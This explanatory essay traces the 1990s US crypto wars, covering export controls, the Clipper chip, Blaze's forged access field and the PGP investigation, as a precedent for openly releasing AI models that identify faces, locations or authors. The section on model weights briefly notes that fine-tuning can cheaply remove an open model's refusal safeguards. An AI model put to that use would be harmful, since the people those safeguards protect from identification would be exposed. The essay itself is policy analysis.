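# The 1990s encryption debates and the open release of AI models that can identify people

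## Encryption, model weights and identification: the terms of the comparison

The crypto wars were a political and legal conflict in the United States over civilian use of encryption, the scrambling of data so that outsiders cannot read it. At their height, from 1993 to 2000, the federal government restricted exports of encryption products and promoted key escrow, a scheme in which a third party keeps a copy of a user's key so that the authorities can decrypt the user's data. The best-known version was a telephone chip called Clipper. Escrow was never widely adopted, and in September 1999 the White House announced the end of nearly all restrictions on exporting retail encryption products, according to Kehl, Wilson and Bankston's *Doomed to Repeat History?* (2015), a history that sides with encryption's defenders.

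People who favour the open release of AI models now cite the failure of the 1990s encryption controls as a precedent. Some of these models can recognise a face, work out where someone took a photograph, or match a pseudonymous account to its author. The precedent may show that openly releasing such capabilities is right, or only that nobody can prevent it, and it is easy to confuse the two conclusions. The first means that the public is better off when everyone has the technology. A person can accept the second, that code crosses borders whatever the law, and still regret it.

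### Keys and key length

An encryption program combines a readable message, the plaintext, with a secret value, the key, to produce ciphertext, which is unreadable without the key. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study of US encryption policy, illustrates this by numbering the letters of the alphabet and adding 1 to each letter of the message. The algorithm is addition, the key is 1, and the recipient subtracts 1 to recover the text. Real algorithms are far more elaborate, but they also separate the method from the key. Because methods tend to leak, designers assume that an eavesdropper already knows the method and make security depend on the key alone. A programmer can therefore publish a good encryption program without exposing its users.

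Cryptographers measure keys in bits, or binary digits. If an algorithm has no hidden shortcut, an attacker has to try keys until one works. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) compares this to a burglar dialling one combination after another on a well-made safe. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, and the attacker tries half of them on average. Each added bit doubles the search, so ten added bits multiply it by 1,024.

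The group calculated the cost of such a search at 1995 prices for 40-bit and 56-bit keys. The last row below extends their calculation to 128-bit keys, with no allowance for faster computers.

| Key length | Possible keys | Average search with $10,000 of off-the-shelf chips | Average search with $10 million of custom chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 minutes | 0.005 seconds |
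| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | a year and a half | 6 minutes |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 7 × 10^21 years | about 5 × 10^16 years |

The US government generally allowed keys of at most 40 bits in mass-market software for export. Two French graduate students had already recovered a 40-bit key from Netscape's software in a few days, using idle time on their school's computers. The Data Encryption Standard, the federal standard since 1977, used 56-bit keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000, according to Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*.

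Faster computers slowly reduce these margins. Blaze and colleagues assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, so a secret that must last 20 years needs a key about 14 bits longer than one that needs protection only now. They put the minimum at the time at 75 bits and recommended 90 for new systems. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, but encrypting with a 128-bit key takes hardly more computation than encrypting with a 40-bit key. A limit on key length therefore protected the government's ability to read messages and saved users almost no computation.

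### Public keys and cheap copies

The systems described so far are called symmetric because the same key encrypts and decrypts the message. The sender and recipient must therefore first share the key in secret, which becomes unmanageable as the network grows. If each pair among *N* people needs its own key, the group needs *N*(*N* − 1)/2 keys, or 499,500 for a thousand people.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way around the problem in 1976. In public-key cryptography, each person has two related keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to its owner, but only the owner's private key can decrypt it. People can list their public keys in a directory, so two people can correspond privately without having met. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed one such system, RSA, in 1977. It relies on the fact that a computer can multiply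 two large prime numbers quickly but takes an extremely long time to recover them from their product, so the product can be made public while the primes stay private. The National Research Council cautioned that nobody had proved factoring to be hard, although attempts to make it easy had so far failed. Public-key systems need much longer keys than symmetric ones and are mainly used to manage the keys of symmetric systems.

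For much of the twentieth century, strong encryption required special equipment or training, and governments guarded both. Encryption software, by contrast, runs on an ordinary computer and can be shared on a floppy disk or as a download. The millionth copy works as well as the first because each user makes a fresh key. Philip Zimmermann, a computer scientist, released one such program, Pretty Good Privacy, to the public in 1991, and he could not take it back once other people had copies.

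### Export controls and "dual-use"

Cremean (2026) defines an export control as a government rule that restricts the movement of goods, services, technology or information across a border. The exporter looks up the item on an official list. If the list requires a licence for that item and destination, the exporter applies for one, and officials may approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions, such as a ban on resale to a third country.

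Under the encryption rules, "export" included posting a program on the internet, where foreigners could download it, as well as physically shipping it abroad. The rules also covered "technical data", meaning information about a controlled item, and officials had applied that category to talks at open scientific meetings inside the United States, where foreign visitors might be listening.

The rules for exporting an item depended on which of two lists it was on. The State Department ran the Munitions List, for items "inherently military in character" whatever their end use. It had no deadline for decisions and could refuse a licence on broad grounds of national interest, and no court could review the refusal. The Commerce Department ran the Commerce Control List. According to the National Research Council, officials there had 120 days to decide and could refuse only on specific grounds, many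 exports needed no prior approval, and the law required the department to consider whether buyers could get an equivalent product from another country, known as foreign availability.

Until late 1996, most encryption with keys longer than 40 bits was on the Munitions List. A vendor could get mass-market software onto the Commerce list by using one of two named algorithms with a 40-bit key. The State Department sent the vendor test data and a random key, and checked that the product returned the right ciphertext. Encryption made only for banking could have keys of any length.

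President Clinton changed the export controls on encryption on 15 November 1996. In a memorandum, the White House (1996) cited the growing civilian use of encryption to protect privacy and the importance of the market to the US economy. The Commerce Department took over commercial encryption products on 30 December, according to the *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002). The a change of list was less generous than it appeared, because the accompanying executive order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), exempted encryption from the duty to consider foreign availability and gave the Justice Department a vote in licensing disputes. It also directed officials to control encryption software for its "functional capacity", regardless of any informational value. Litigants were arguing at the time that source code is speech, so Clinton was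 taking a side in an open dispute.

The products that moved were "dual-use", which in the 1990s meant they had both military and civilian applications. The current regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, applies the term to items that have civil applications as well as military, terrorist or mass-destruction ones. Writers on AI often use it more loosely, for anything that can help or harm. A stalker's misuse of a face-search tool makes the tool dual-use in this loose sense, but would not by itself make it dual-use in the legal sense. The tool could still be subject to export control, because the same regulations can also cover purely civilian items.

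### Model weights, hosting and fine-tuning

An AI model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds to an input. They are the expensive part of the model because producing them takes a long computation, but they are stored in a file that anyone can copy.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes this from open source, which in science and software implies access to everything needed to reproduce a work. Many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or part of the code, so users can run and alter the model but cannot reproduce it.

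With a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's servers. The user sends a question or an image over the internet and gets back an answer, so the developer can monitor requests, refuse some of them, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes one such withdrawal. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide, which a developer cannot do once the weights are on other people's machines.

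Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of new examples, which changes its weights. A user might fine-tune a general image model on street scenes from one city so that it locates photographs of that city more accurately. The same technique can remove a developer's safeguards, such as a trained tendency to refuse to name people in pictures. Özcan and colleagues say that the cost and effort of such changes are minimal, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken safeguards by accident. A licence can forbid particular uses but may be hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but its open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

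Export law has covered model weights only briefly. In January 2025 the Commerce Department created a control on the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with at least 10^26 computer operations. The law firm WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) pointed out that the control excluded any model whose weights were already "published", and therefore many open-weight models. The department never enforced the wider rule that contained the control, according to its Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It deleted the control effective 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

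### Verification, identification and their errors

Verification checks whether a person is who they claim to be. The system tests the claim against something that person would know, such as a password, something they would have, such as a card, or a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. A phone that unlocks when it recognizes its owner's face is doing verification. It makes one comparison, usually with the owner's cooperation.

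Identification means working out who someone is when there is no claimed identity to check. The system compares an unknown face or writing sample with a gallery, the collection of known people it searches, and returns the most likely names, if any. The person being identified need not take part or even know. Deanonymisation, finding the real identity behind a pseudonymous account or record, is a form of identification. Finding where someone took a photograph is a related task, with places as the candidates.

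A face-matching system produces more false matches when it searches a larger gallery. A system that wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons has a good record for unlocking a phone. But if the same system searches a gallery of one million, each search will produce about ten false matches on average, plus the true one if the person is in the gallery and the system finds it.

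Precision and recall measure how well an identification system performs. Precision is the share of claimed matches that are correct, and recall is the share of true matches that the system finds.

precision = correct matches ÷ all matches claimed

recall = correct matches ÷ all true matches that exist

In a hypothetical case, an investigator searches for the owners of 1,000 pseudonymous accounts, 600 of whom are in the gallery. The system names 200 people, 180 of them correctly. Its precision is 180/200, or 90%, and its recall is 180/600, or 30%. The operator can usually have the system answer only when the evidence is very strong, which tends to raise precision and lower recall. Higher recall exposes more of the people who were relying on a pseudonym. Lower precision means that a larger share of the names are wrong, and an innocent person may be blamed for someone else's account.

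Encryption and identification differ in whose information is at stake. A person who encrypts a file hides their own data, while a person who runs a face search learns a fact about someone else, who has usually not agreed to the search and cannot avoid it by declining to install the software. The contrast is imperfect, since encryption can also conceal evidence of crimes against other people, and identification can help a reporter establish where a video was filmed. It remains to be tested whether the difference still holds given these complications, and whether it counts against the claim that release is right, the claim that release is unavoidable, or neither.

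## The government's case for controlling encryption

Federal officials in the 1990s wanted Americans to have encryption, but they wanted strong encryption to come with exceptional access, a built-in means for the authorities to read encrypted data without the user's cooperation. Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, argued for this before Congress year after year. Stewart Baker defended it as general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and designs codes for the federal government. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who advised the FBI, made the academic case for it.

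The policy aimed to preserve court-ordered wiretaps and foreign intelligence, and to delay the building of strong encryption into ordinary phones and software. Officials often treated these aims as one, but a control could fail at one and still serve another. For example, an export limit that a careful spy evaded might still keep encryption out of a mass-market telephone.

### Court-ordered wiretaps

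Denning gave the police view in a February 1994 report, "Encryption and Law Enforcement". Blasingame (1994), in *D.Denning Reply*, forwarded it to the cypherpunks, a mailing list of encryption advocates, commenting that she seemed to want a police state. Denning wrote that federal and state agencies obtained 7,467 court orders for interceptions from 1982 to 1991. By the end of 1991, those orders had led to 35,851 arrests and 19,259 convictions, with some trials still pending. Almost two-thirds of the orders concerned drugs. In the "Pizza Connection" case, an investigation of $1.6 billion in heroin imports led to the indictment of 57 high-level traffickers in the United States and five in Italy.

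David Banisar of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an advocacy group, thought the numbers were small. He told a conference in Chicago in March 1994 that US police had made 14 million arrests in 1992 and attributed only a couple of thousand to electronic surveillance, which includes hidden microphones as well as wiretaps (Tufte, 1994, *cfp '94 transcript*). Denning had already answered this point in her report, noting that the law allowed a wiretap only when other methods had failed, looked unlikely to succeed or were too dangerous, and that the people caught were often the leaders of criminal groups. However, her totals do not show how many convictions would have failed without a wiretap, and telephone encryption does not stop hidden microphones.

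Officials presented controls on encryption as the conservative position, one that would preserve existing police powers. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches but lets police search with a warrant. Freeh (1996), in *Impact of Encryption on Law Enforcement and Public Safety*, told senators that a warrant would have "no practical value" against encryption that police could not open. Baker argued in Chicago that if everyone used escrowed encryption, "the world would look like the world we live in today", except that illegal eavesdroppers would hear nothing. In his view, those who wanted unreadable encryption on every network were the ones proposing a leap into the unknown.

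The evidence of actual harm was thin, as some officials admitted. Denning reported that there were no "dead bodies" as yet. Three years later Freeh (1997), in *Encryption*, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that encryption had frustrated 5 of the FBI's court-authorised interceptions in 1995 and 12 in 1996. He also said that over three years the number of computer-related cases involving encryption or password protection had grown from 20 to 140, or from 2 to 7 percent of cases with electronically stored evidence. The second count mixes encryption with ordinary passwords, and it doesn't show how often either one stopped investigators from getting the evidence.

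Only one of the four cases Freeh listed was a surveillance operation that encryption had frustrated, and it involved a drug trafficker who used a telephone encryption device. Russian intelligence had told the spy Aldrich Ames to encrypt his files, and police in Manila had seized a laptop with encrypted files about a plot to blow up 11 airliners, but the authorities had caught both Ames and the plotter. The police case therefore rested mainly on a forecast. Freeh and Denning expected encryption equipment to be everywhere by the time the damage appeared, so they wanted Congress and industry to act before then.

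### Foreign intelligence

Officials said much less publicly about foreign intelligence. In *Crime and Crypto on the Information Superhighway* (1995), Denning called encryption a "dual edged sword" that could protect against espionage but also interfere with foreign intelligence operations. In *The future of cryptography* (1996), she described export controls as a way to lessen that interference. Freeh agreed in 1997 that export controls existed mainly for national security and foreign policy, and said police worried more about encryption inside the United States.

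Key escrow alone did little for this second aim, because a foreign ministry was unlikely to buy a telephone if it knew that US agencies held the keys. The aim was better served by export limits, which kept the world's leading software companies from selling strong encryption abroad. An intelligence agency that collects traffic in bulk also loses more from encryption than the police do, since it cannot get a warrant to seize a suspect's computer in another country.

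The size of the benefit was secret, so outsiders could not weigh it against the cost to exporters. But according to MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes *1995-97* (2005), most members of the National Research Council's panel had security clearances, and the panel concluded after classified briefings that the secret details did not change the overall policy debate.

Later interviews give a better idea of what the agencies feared. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed former officials in early 2021. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the Clinton administration's committee on encryption, told them that commercial products threatened intelligence collection far more than free programs such as Pretty Good Privacy. Baker recalled that the NSA would have settled for a guarantee that no company making over $10 million a year would write encryption software. The agency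 believed that smaller firms would make mistakes it could exploit. The officials were recalling events from a quarter of a century earlier and had a professional legacy to defend, but their accounts agree with what Baker argued in 1994 about the mass market.

### Delaying encryption by default

Opponents asked why any criminal would choose a telephone that the police could tap. Baker told the Chicago audience not to overestimate the intelligence of crooks, but his main answer was that he worried less about the few people who bought voice scramblers than about encryption becoming standard. He feared that in five to ten years every phone costing $75 or more would have an "encrypt" button that worked with every other phone, so criminals would have secure calls without planning for them.

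Baker also thought the government might accidentally spread encryption that police could not open. The NSA designed encryption for federal agencies, whose large orders would lower the price of a good design until private buyers adopted it too. He argued that the government therefore had some responsibility to buy only designs that police could still open if the designs spread.

Supporters of encryption controls argued that the controls could work even if some people evaded them. James Kallstrom, a former chief of the FBI's Engineering Section whom Denning cited, assumed that most manufacturers would not build a device without a large legal market. Denning expected illegal products to be harder to use, more prone to security flaws and unable to communicate with licensed ones. Freeh pointed out in 1996 that even criminals would need compatible equipment to deal with banks and other legitimate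 organisations. He conceded that buyers could find strong encryption overseas, but said such products were "simply not ubiquitous" and had not become part of the basic operating systems used there.

Export limits supported the same aim inside the United States, although no law restricted the encryption Americans could use at home. Jarvis and Martin note that manufacturers often sold the weak export version to domestic customers too, instead of making a separate strong one.

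In a 1995 remark preserved by Elon University, Denning said it would be "folly" to let technology completely override the capacity for surveillance. She also thought it safer to build the capacity in early and restrict its use by law than to try to add it later to millions of devices already sold. This argument depends on officials obeying the restrictions and on the built-in access not weakening the system.

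Mike Godwin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked Baker in Chicago whether a democracy knowingly accepts that people will misuse some technologies, such as the printing press. Baker agreed that it does, but said society has to weigh each technology separately. It allows cars, for instance, but requires licence plates. Godwin replied that the Constitution protects communication more explicitly than driving. Neither man disputed that encryption had both legitimate and harmful uses, but they disagreed about whether the government could set conditions on private conversation before anyone had done wrong.

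### How the Clipper chip worked

The government's first attempt to put these arguments into practice began with the TSD-3600, which the telephone company AT&T announced in 1992. The device cost about $1,200, sat between a phone and its handset, and encrypted calls with the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard. Matt Blaze, who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative and that the government persuaded AT&T to use it. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, and AT&T announced that its device would contain one. The government later bought several thousand of the devices.

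Clipper encrypted calls with Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and classified. Skipjack used 80-bit keys, so an attacker trying every key would face about 17 million (2^24) times as many as with the 56-bit standard. The secrecy helped enforce escrow, because anyone who knew the cipher could have written a program that used it and left out the government's access. Manufacturers could therefore obtain Skipjack only inside tamper-resistant chips. The government let a small panel of outside experts, including Denning, examine the cipher, but other researchers could not check its strength themselves. Baker answered "No" when a questioner in Chicago asked whether Skipjack contained a weakness that let the NSA listen without the escrowed keys.

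Each chip had a serial number and its own secret device key. The government split the device key between two escrow agents, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Treasury Department's Automated Systems Division. Combining the two parts with exclusive-or, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match, produced the key. For example, if the two parts began 0110 and 1101, the key began 1011. When one part is random, neither agent can learn anything about the key from its own part alone.

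At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a fresh 80-bit session key to encrypt the conversation. The chip also produced a Law Enforcement Access Field, a block of 128 bits made up of:

- the session key, encrypted with the chip's device key (80 bits)
- the chip's serial number (32 bits)
- a checksum, a short value computed from other data so that the receiver can detect a false or altered field (16 bits)

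The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" common to all compatible chips and sent it with the call. To stop users from leaving the field out, the designers built the receiving chip to decrypt nothing until it received a valid one.

Police with a court order recorded the call together with its access field. They opened the field with the family key, read the serial number and gave it to the escrow agents, who each returned one part of the device key. The police combined the parts, used the device key to recover the session key, and decrypted the call with that. They could then decrypt the chip's other calls without returning to the agents. Denning considered this speed essential, since a tapped line might carry hundreds of calls a day and police investigating a kidnapping could not wait for a long search. The rules required the keys to be destroyed when the wiretap ended.

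The legal safeguards depended on the executive branch, which wrote the escrow procedures. Blaze, who was in the Chicago audience, asked whether letting one branch of government change those procedures at will was a risk. Baker called that a reasonable concern, but replied that Congress and the Fourth Amendment set the framework and that unauthorised interception was already a felony.

### Forging the access field

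Within weeks Blaze had found a different problem. The NSA had given him a prototype PC card for computer files and email, which contained a more advanced chip with the same escrow system. He tested it through its normal interface, without opening the hardware or trying to break Skipjack, and published the result in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994).

The receiving chip had to verify that an access field was genuine without having the sender's device key or serial number. It could use only the checksum, which depended on the session key and other values that both chips had. That was enough to catch simple tricks, such as reusing a field from an earlier session or changing a single bit of a genuine one. Blaze's card rejected both.

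A 16-bit checksum, however, has only 2^16, or 65,536, possible values. When a chip decrypts a random 128-bit string with the family key, the result is in effect random too, so its checksum is right by luck once in 65,536 times. A cheating sender can generate random strings, test each on their own card, and send the first one that passes. Blaze's equipment needed about 38 milliseconds for each try:

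65,536 tries × 38 milliseconds = 2,490,368 milliseconds, or about 42 minutes

The work is easy to split among cards, and Blaze calculated that 60 of them would need less than 45 seconds. Some accounts from 1994 give 28 minutes for one card, the figure in his May draft. Bellovin (1994), in *Matt Blaze's Clipper attack*, reached the same number by assuming 2^15 tries at 50 milliseconds each. Halving the number of tries is correct when searching a list that contains one right key. Here each random string has the same small chance of working, so the average is the full 65,536 tries.

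The recipient's chip accepted the forged field and decrypted the message normally. An investigator who opened the field found a valid checksum, but the serial number was meaningless and the session key was useless. The forgery removed the guarantee of government access even when the recipient used unmodified equipment. Skipjack still protected the message's contents, and Blaze remarked that the users were in one sense safer, because an attacker could no longer use the access field to read their messages.

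The attack was practical for email, fax and stored files, where software could search in the background. It was much less practical for telephone calls, which were the government's main reason for wanting Clipper. The phones agreed on a new session key for each call, so a caller could not prepare a forgery in advance and would have to wait about 42 minutes for the conversation to start. Two people who both wanted to cheat had quicker methods. For example, the recipient's card could generate an access field and feed it back to itself, so that the sender never transmitted one.

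*NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (Ferguson, 1994) reposts NIST's statement of 2 June 1994, which accepted Blaze's reasoning but denied that he had found a flaw. NIST said the designers had known about the attack and had accepted that a user could defeat the access field with "substantial time and trouble". Industry had at first opposed any checksum, because a transmission error could then block a call, and had agreed to one only if the whole field stayed within 128 bits. The designers had also lengthened the serial number from 25 to 32 bits to make room for several manufacturers, which left 16 bits for the checksum. NIST judged this length sufficient for telephones and promised extra safeguards in the production version of the PC card.

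The reply was sound for telephone calls. Blaze's own suggested repairs also had drawbacks. A 32- or 64-bit checksum would defeat the search, but the longer field would require re-engineering much of the system. A two-second delay for each check would slow the forger only about 50-fold and would annoy every honest user. If the chip shut down after too many bad fields, a vandal could disable it by sending noise.

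NIST also said that anyone who wanted to avoid surveillance would more likely buy a device without escrow or encrypt the message a second time with another product. In defending the checksum this way, NIST conceded that Clipper could not guarantee access to a determined person's calls, whatever the checksum's length. Clipper could help the police only if most people, including most criminals, used the standard equipment as it came, so the wiretap aim depended on making Clipper the default.

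### From Clipper to key recovery

According to Blaze, AT&T remained the only company to ship a full product based on the system. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes describe Clipper as "dead as a serious proposal" by mid-1994. The administration kept pursuing escrow but dropped the features that industry disliked most: the secret cipher, the special chip and the government's custody of the keys. It relied more on the export rules to encourage adoption.

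On 17 August 1995 the administration proposed to allow the export of encryption software with keys of up to 64 bits if approved private organisations held spare keys in escrow. Denning gives the limit as 64 bits and MIT OpenCourseWare as 56. Either limit would have allowed the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES) but not its stronger successor, triple DES. The products also had to be unable to work with unescrowed ones. Opponents called the plan "Clipper II" and objected that this condition would push escrow into domestic use.

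A White House paper of May 1996 proposed another approach, in which users who registered their encryption keys with a certification authority would also deposit them with an escrow agent. Certification authorities are organisations that assure people using public-key encryption that a key belongs to the person named on it. By that summer officials had begun to say "key recovery", in part because "key escrow" had attracted so much criticism.

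In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore announced the terms that would accompany commercial encryption's move to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to building key recovery into later ones. Licences lasted six months at a time, and companies that made too little progress could lose them. Products with key recovery could use keys of any length. After the two years, anything above 40 bits would again need escrow. Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, formed a Key Recovery Alliance, which grew to about 60 members. Its members stressed the commercial uses of spare keys, such as recovering a former employee's files, and opposed any government mandate.

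Commercial demand for spare keys covered only part of what the police wanted. A company may need a spare key to its stored files, but it has little reason to keep one for a telephone call that has ended. Freeh acknowledged this in 1997 and concluded that the market would not meet law enforcement's needs. A group of cryptographers had warned in May of that year that access on the scale he wanted would itself create serious security risks.

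The programme was voluntary, but the FBI had wanted more from the start. Jarvis and Martin quote a classified 1992 FBI report that recommended banning encryption that police could not decrypt in real time. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, obtained internal FBI documents. According to its *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*, they show that the bureau thought Clipper-type encryption had to be mandatory. In July 1996, Freeh (1996) confirmed to a senator that he would consider mandatory controls if voluntary escrow failed, and import controls "if the country was flooded with foreign robust encryption".

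Farber (1997) circulated a report, *FBI calls for mandatory key escrow*, of a September 1997 Senate hearing at which law enforcement officials asked for access to be built into all encryption sold in the United States, "like an airbag in a car". The request gave opponents good grounds to treat the voluntary scheme as a first step toward a mandatory one. It does not prove that Baker was being dishonest when he told the Chicago audience that there was no secret plan, since the FBI did not decide policy for the whole administration.

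### Predictions that later evidence can test

Supporters of the controls made these forecasts between 1994 and 1997. Several were conditional, and the conditions belong to the prediction.

1. February 1994, unsolved crimes: Denning reported an FBI estimate that the war on drugs would be "substantially, if not totally, lost" if police lost electronic surveillance. Kallstrom expected a "horror show" if encryption without police access spread through the market.

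2. February 1994, uptake of Clipper: Denning thought that market forces and government purchasing might make Clipper's standard the usual one for telephone encryption in the United States.

3. March 1994, encryption by default: Baker foresaw that within five to ten years, or between 1999 and 2004, every phone costing $75 or more might have an encryption button compatible with every other phone.

4. March 1994, foreign restrictions: Baker predicted that more countries would refuse to tolerate unreadable encryption on their networks, although the United States would not join them.

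5. March 1995, lost wiretaps: Freeh told a House committee that criminals' telephone conversations would become indecipherable to police unless the government resolved the issue soon, in testimony that MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, reproduces. The relevant measure is the share of wiretaps in which encryption kept police from the contents.

6. February 1996, voluntary escrow: Denning expected permission to export strong products to give vendors a powerful reason to adopt escrow, and fear of losing keys to give customers a reason to buy it. She allowed that cheaper products without escrow might undermine a purely voluntary scheme.

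7. July 1996, a world standard: Freeh predicted that if escrowed products spread widely and did not work with others, almost everyone on the global network would use them, criminals included.

8. July 1996, looser export limits: Freeh warned that if the United States relaxed its export controls, other countries might well impose import controls to keep American encryption out.

9. July 1997, crime and terrorism: Freeh predicted that widespread encryption without key recovery "ultimately will devastate our ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism". His count of 12 frustrated FBI interceptions in 1996 provides a starting point for comparison.

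## The case against controlling encryption

Opponents of the government's policy worked together despite having different reasons for fighting it. Cypherpunks and civil libertarians wanted communications that the state could not read, cryptographers thought escrow would weaken computer security, and computer companies wanted to sell the same product at home and abroad. When NIST invited comments on Clipper in 1993, only two of the 320 replies were favourable, according to Kehl and colleagues. Commenters are rarely typical of the public, but a CNN/Time poll in March 1994 also found that 80 percent of Americans opposed the chip.

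The opponents relied on five arguments:

- **Futility:** controls cannot work, because software is easy to copy and foreign suppliers will sell what American firms may not.
- **Self-defence:** people need encryption to protect themselves against criminals, spies and governments, including their own.
- **No safe compromise:** any access built in for the authorities also gives other people a way in.
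- **Code is speech:** a program is a form of writing, so requiring a licence to publish it is censorship.
- **Punish the crime:** the law should penalise people who use encryption to commit crimes, and leave the tool alone.

### Private speech and state power

Eric Hughes, a founder of the cypherpunks, said Clipper "creates the ears of Big Brother". The cypherpunks planned a boycott of AT&T for agreeing to use the chip. Advocacy groups testified in Congress and circulated petitions, one of which drew more than 50,000 signatures.

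Philip Zimmermann made the self-defence argument to a Senate subcommittee in June 1996. In *Zimmermann's Senate testimony* (1996), he compared older surveillance to fishing with a hook and line. An official had to steam open each letter or listen to each call, which limited how many people the government could watch. Email removed that limit because a computer could scan everyone's messages for keywords, which he likened to driftnet fishing. He therefore thought the police were wrong to describe controls as preserving the status quo, since surveillance was becoming easier and only strong encryption could keep privacy at its earlier level.

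He also distrusted legal safeguards. A communications network lasts for generations, he argued, but a new government can change the law overnight and inherit whatever access its predecessors built. He cited the FBI's spying on the civil rights and anti-war movements, including its wiretap on Martin Luther King's phone. These examples were relevant to the government's case because Baker had said the courts and the criminal law would protect against misuse of Clipper.

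Jerry Berman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, argued at the same hearing that a global network needed decentralised tools in users' hands and that central government mandates suited it poorly (Berman, 1996, *Testimony of Jerry Berman*).

The government replied that escrow would give people the self-defence they needed, since it would shut out everyone except officials with legal authority. The administration's stated policy, listed in *Basic Principles of Current National Cryptography Policy*, was also to seek no restriction on domestic use. These assurances addressed the fear of criminals better than Zimmermann's fear of a future government. He conceded that encryption would help criminals hide their activities, but thought the net effect of more privacy would be positive. He did not estimate the size of the harm or the benefit.

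### The Pretty Good Privacy case

Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) because he thought Congress might soon restrict encryption. In January 1991 Senator Joe Biden had added a passage to an anti-terrorism bill saying that communications companies should ensure the government could obtain the plain text of messages when the law authorised it. Zimmermann finished his program before the non-binding passage was defeated, and gave it away in June 1991. He wanted it to spread widely "to inoculate the body politic", he wrote in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a statement for a lawsuit filed in 1995.

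Zimmermann wanted people to share the program on diskettes and stated that nobody should use or download it outside the United States. Someone else then posted it to an internet newsgroup, according to the National Research Council, and copies went abroad. The US Customs Service investigated whether he had broken the arms-export rules, a crime that carried up to 51 months in prison, as Charles Arthur reported in *The Independent*. Zimmermann told the House in October 1993 that his lawyer had advised him not to answer questions about the case, according to *Testimony of Philip Zimmermann*. In November 1994 customs officers detained him at Dulles airport as he returned from a speaking tour and questioned him without a lawyer, although he repeatedly asked for one.

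Zimmermann and MIT Press tested the export rules with a book. *PGP: Source Code and Internals*, published in March 1995, contained PGP's entire source code, the human-readable instructions that a computer translates into a working program. MIT Press printed it in a typeface that scanners could read, so a buyer abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program. In January 1995 the publisher had asked the State Department to confirm that the export rules did not cover the book. It later wrote that it would publish unless it heard back within ten days. The department had still not replied when Zimmermann made his declaration, and he had heard informally that the agencies could not agree.

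In a similar earlier case, an engineer named Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* and a floppy disk containing the source code printed in the book. The department allowed the book but refused the disk. Cryptographers objected that terrorists could type in the code from the book.

The National Research Council gave a rationale for both decisions. Typing in the code takes effort and introduces errors, and a policy of denial depends on many small barriers, none sufficient alone. In Zimmermann's case, two copies of a good program abroad would hardly matter to an intelligence agency, but 20 million might. The export rules did not mention the number of users, so officials could act against mass adoption only by treating the program itself as a weapon. The panel still said the rules looked "manifestly ridiculous" when pushed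 to an extreme.

The book showed why opponents said that code is speech. If people may publish a text on paper, it is hard to explain why they need a licence to publish the same text on a disk. The government replied that software performs a function as well as expressing ideas. Code on a disk is nearly ready to encrypt messages, and the government said it aimed to control that function, whatever ideas the code conveyed. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had taken this dispute to court in 1995.

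The Justice Department closed its investigation of Zimmermann in January 1996 without charging him. In June, Zimmermann told the Senate that Amnesty International was using PGP and that other groups were using it to protect witnesses to abuses in the Balkans, Burma, Guatemala and Tibet. The three-year investigation had not stopped the program from spreading. Because the case never came to trial, it did not settle whether posting encryption software on the internet was a crime.

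### Why cryptographers distrusted key recovery

*The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) made the most detailed argument that no compromise was safe. Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists wrote it, including Whitfield Diffie; Ronald Rivest, who had co-invented RSA; and Matt Blaze, who had shown how to forge Clipper's access field. They examined the consequences of the government's own requirements, whoever held the keys and however engineers designed the system, rather than judging any one product.

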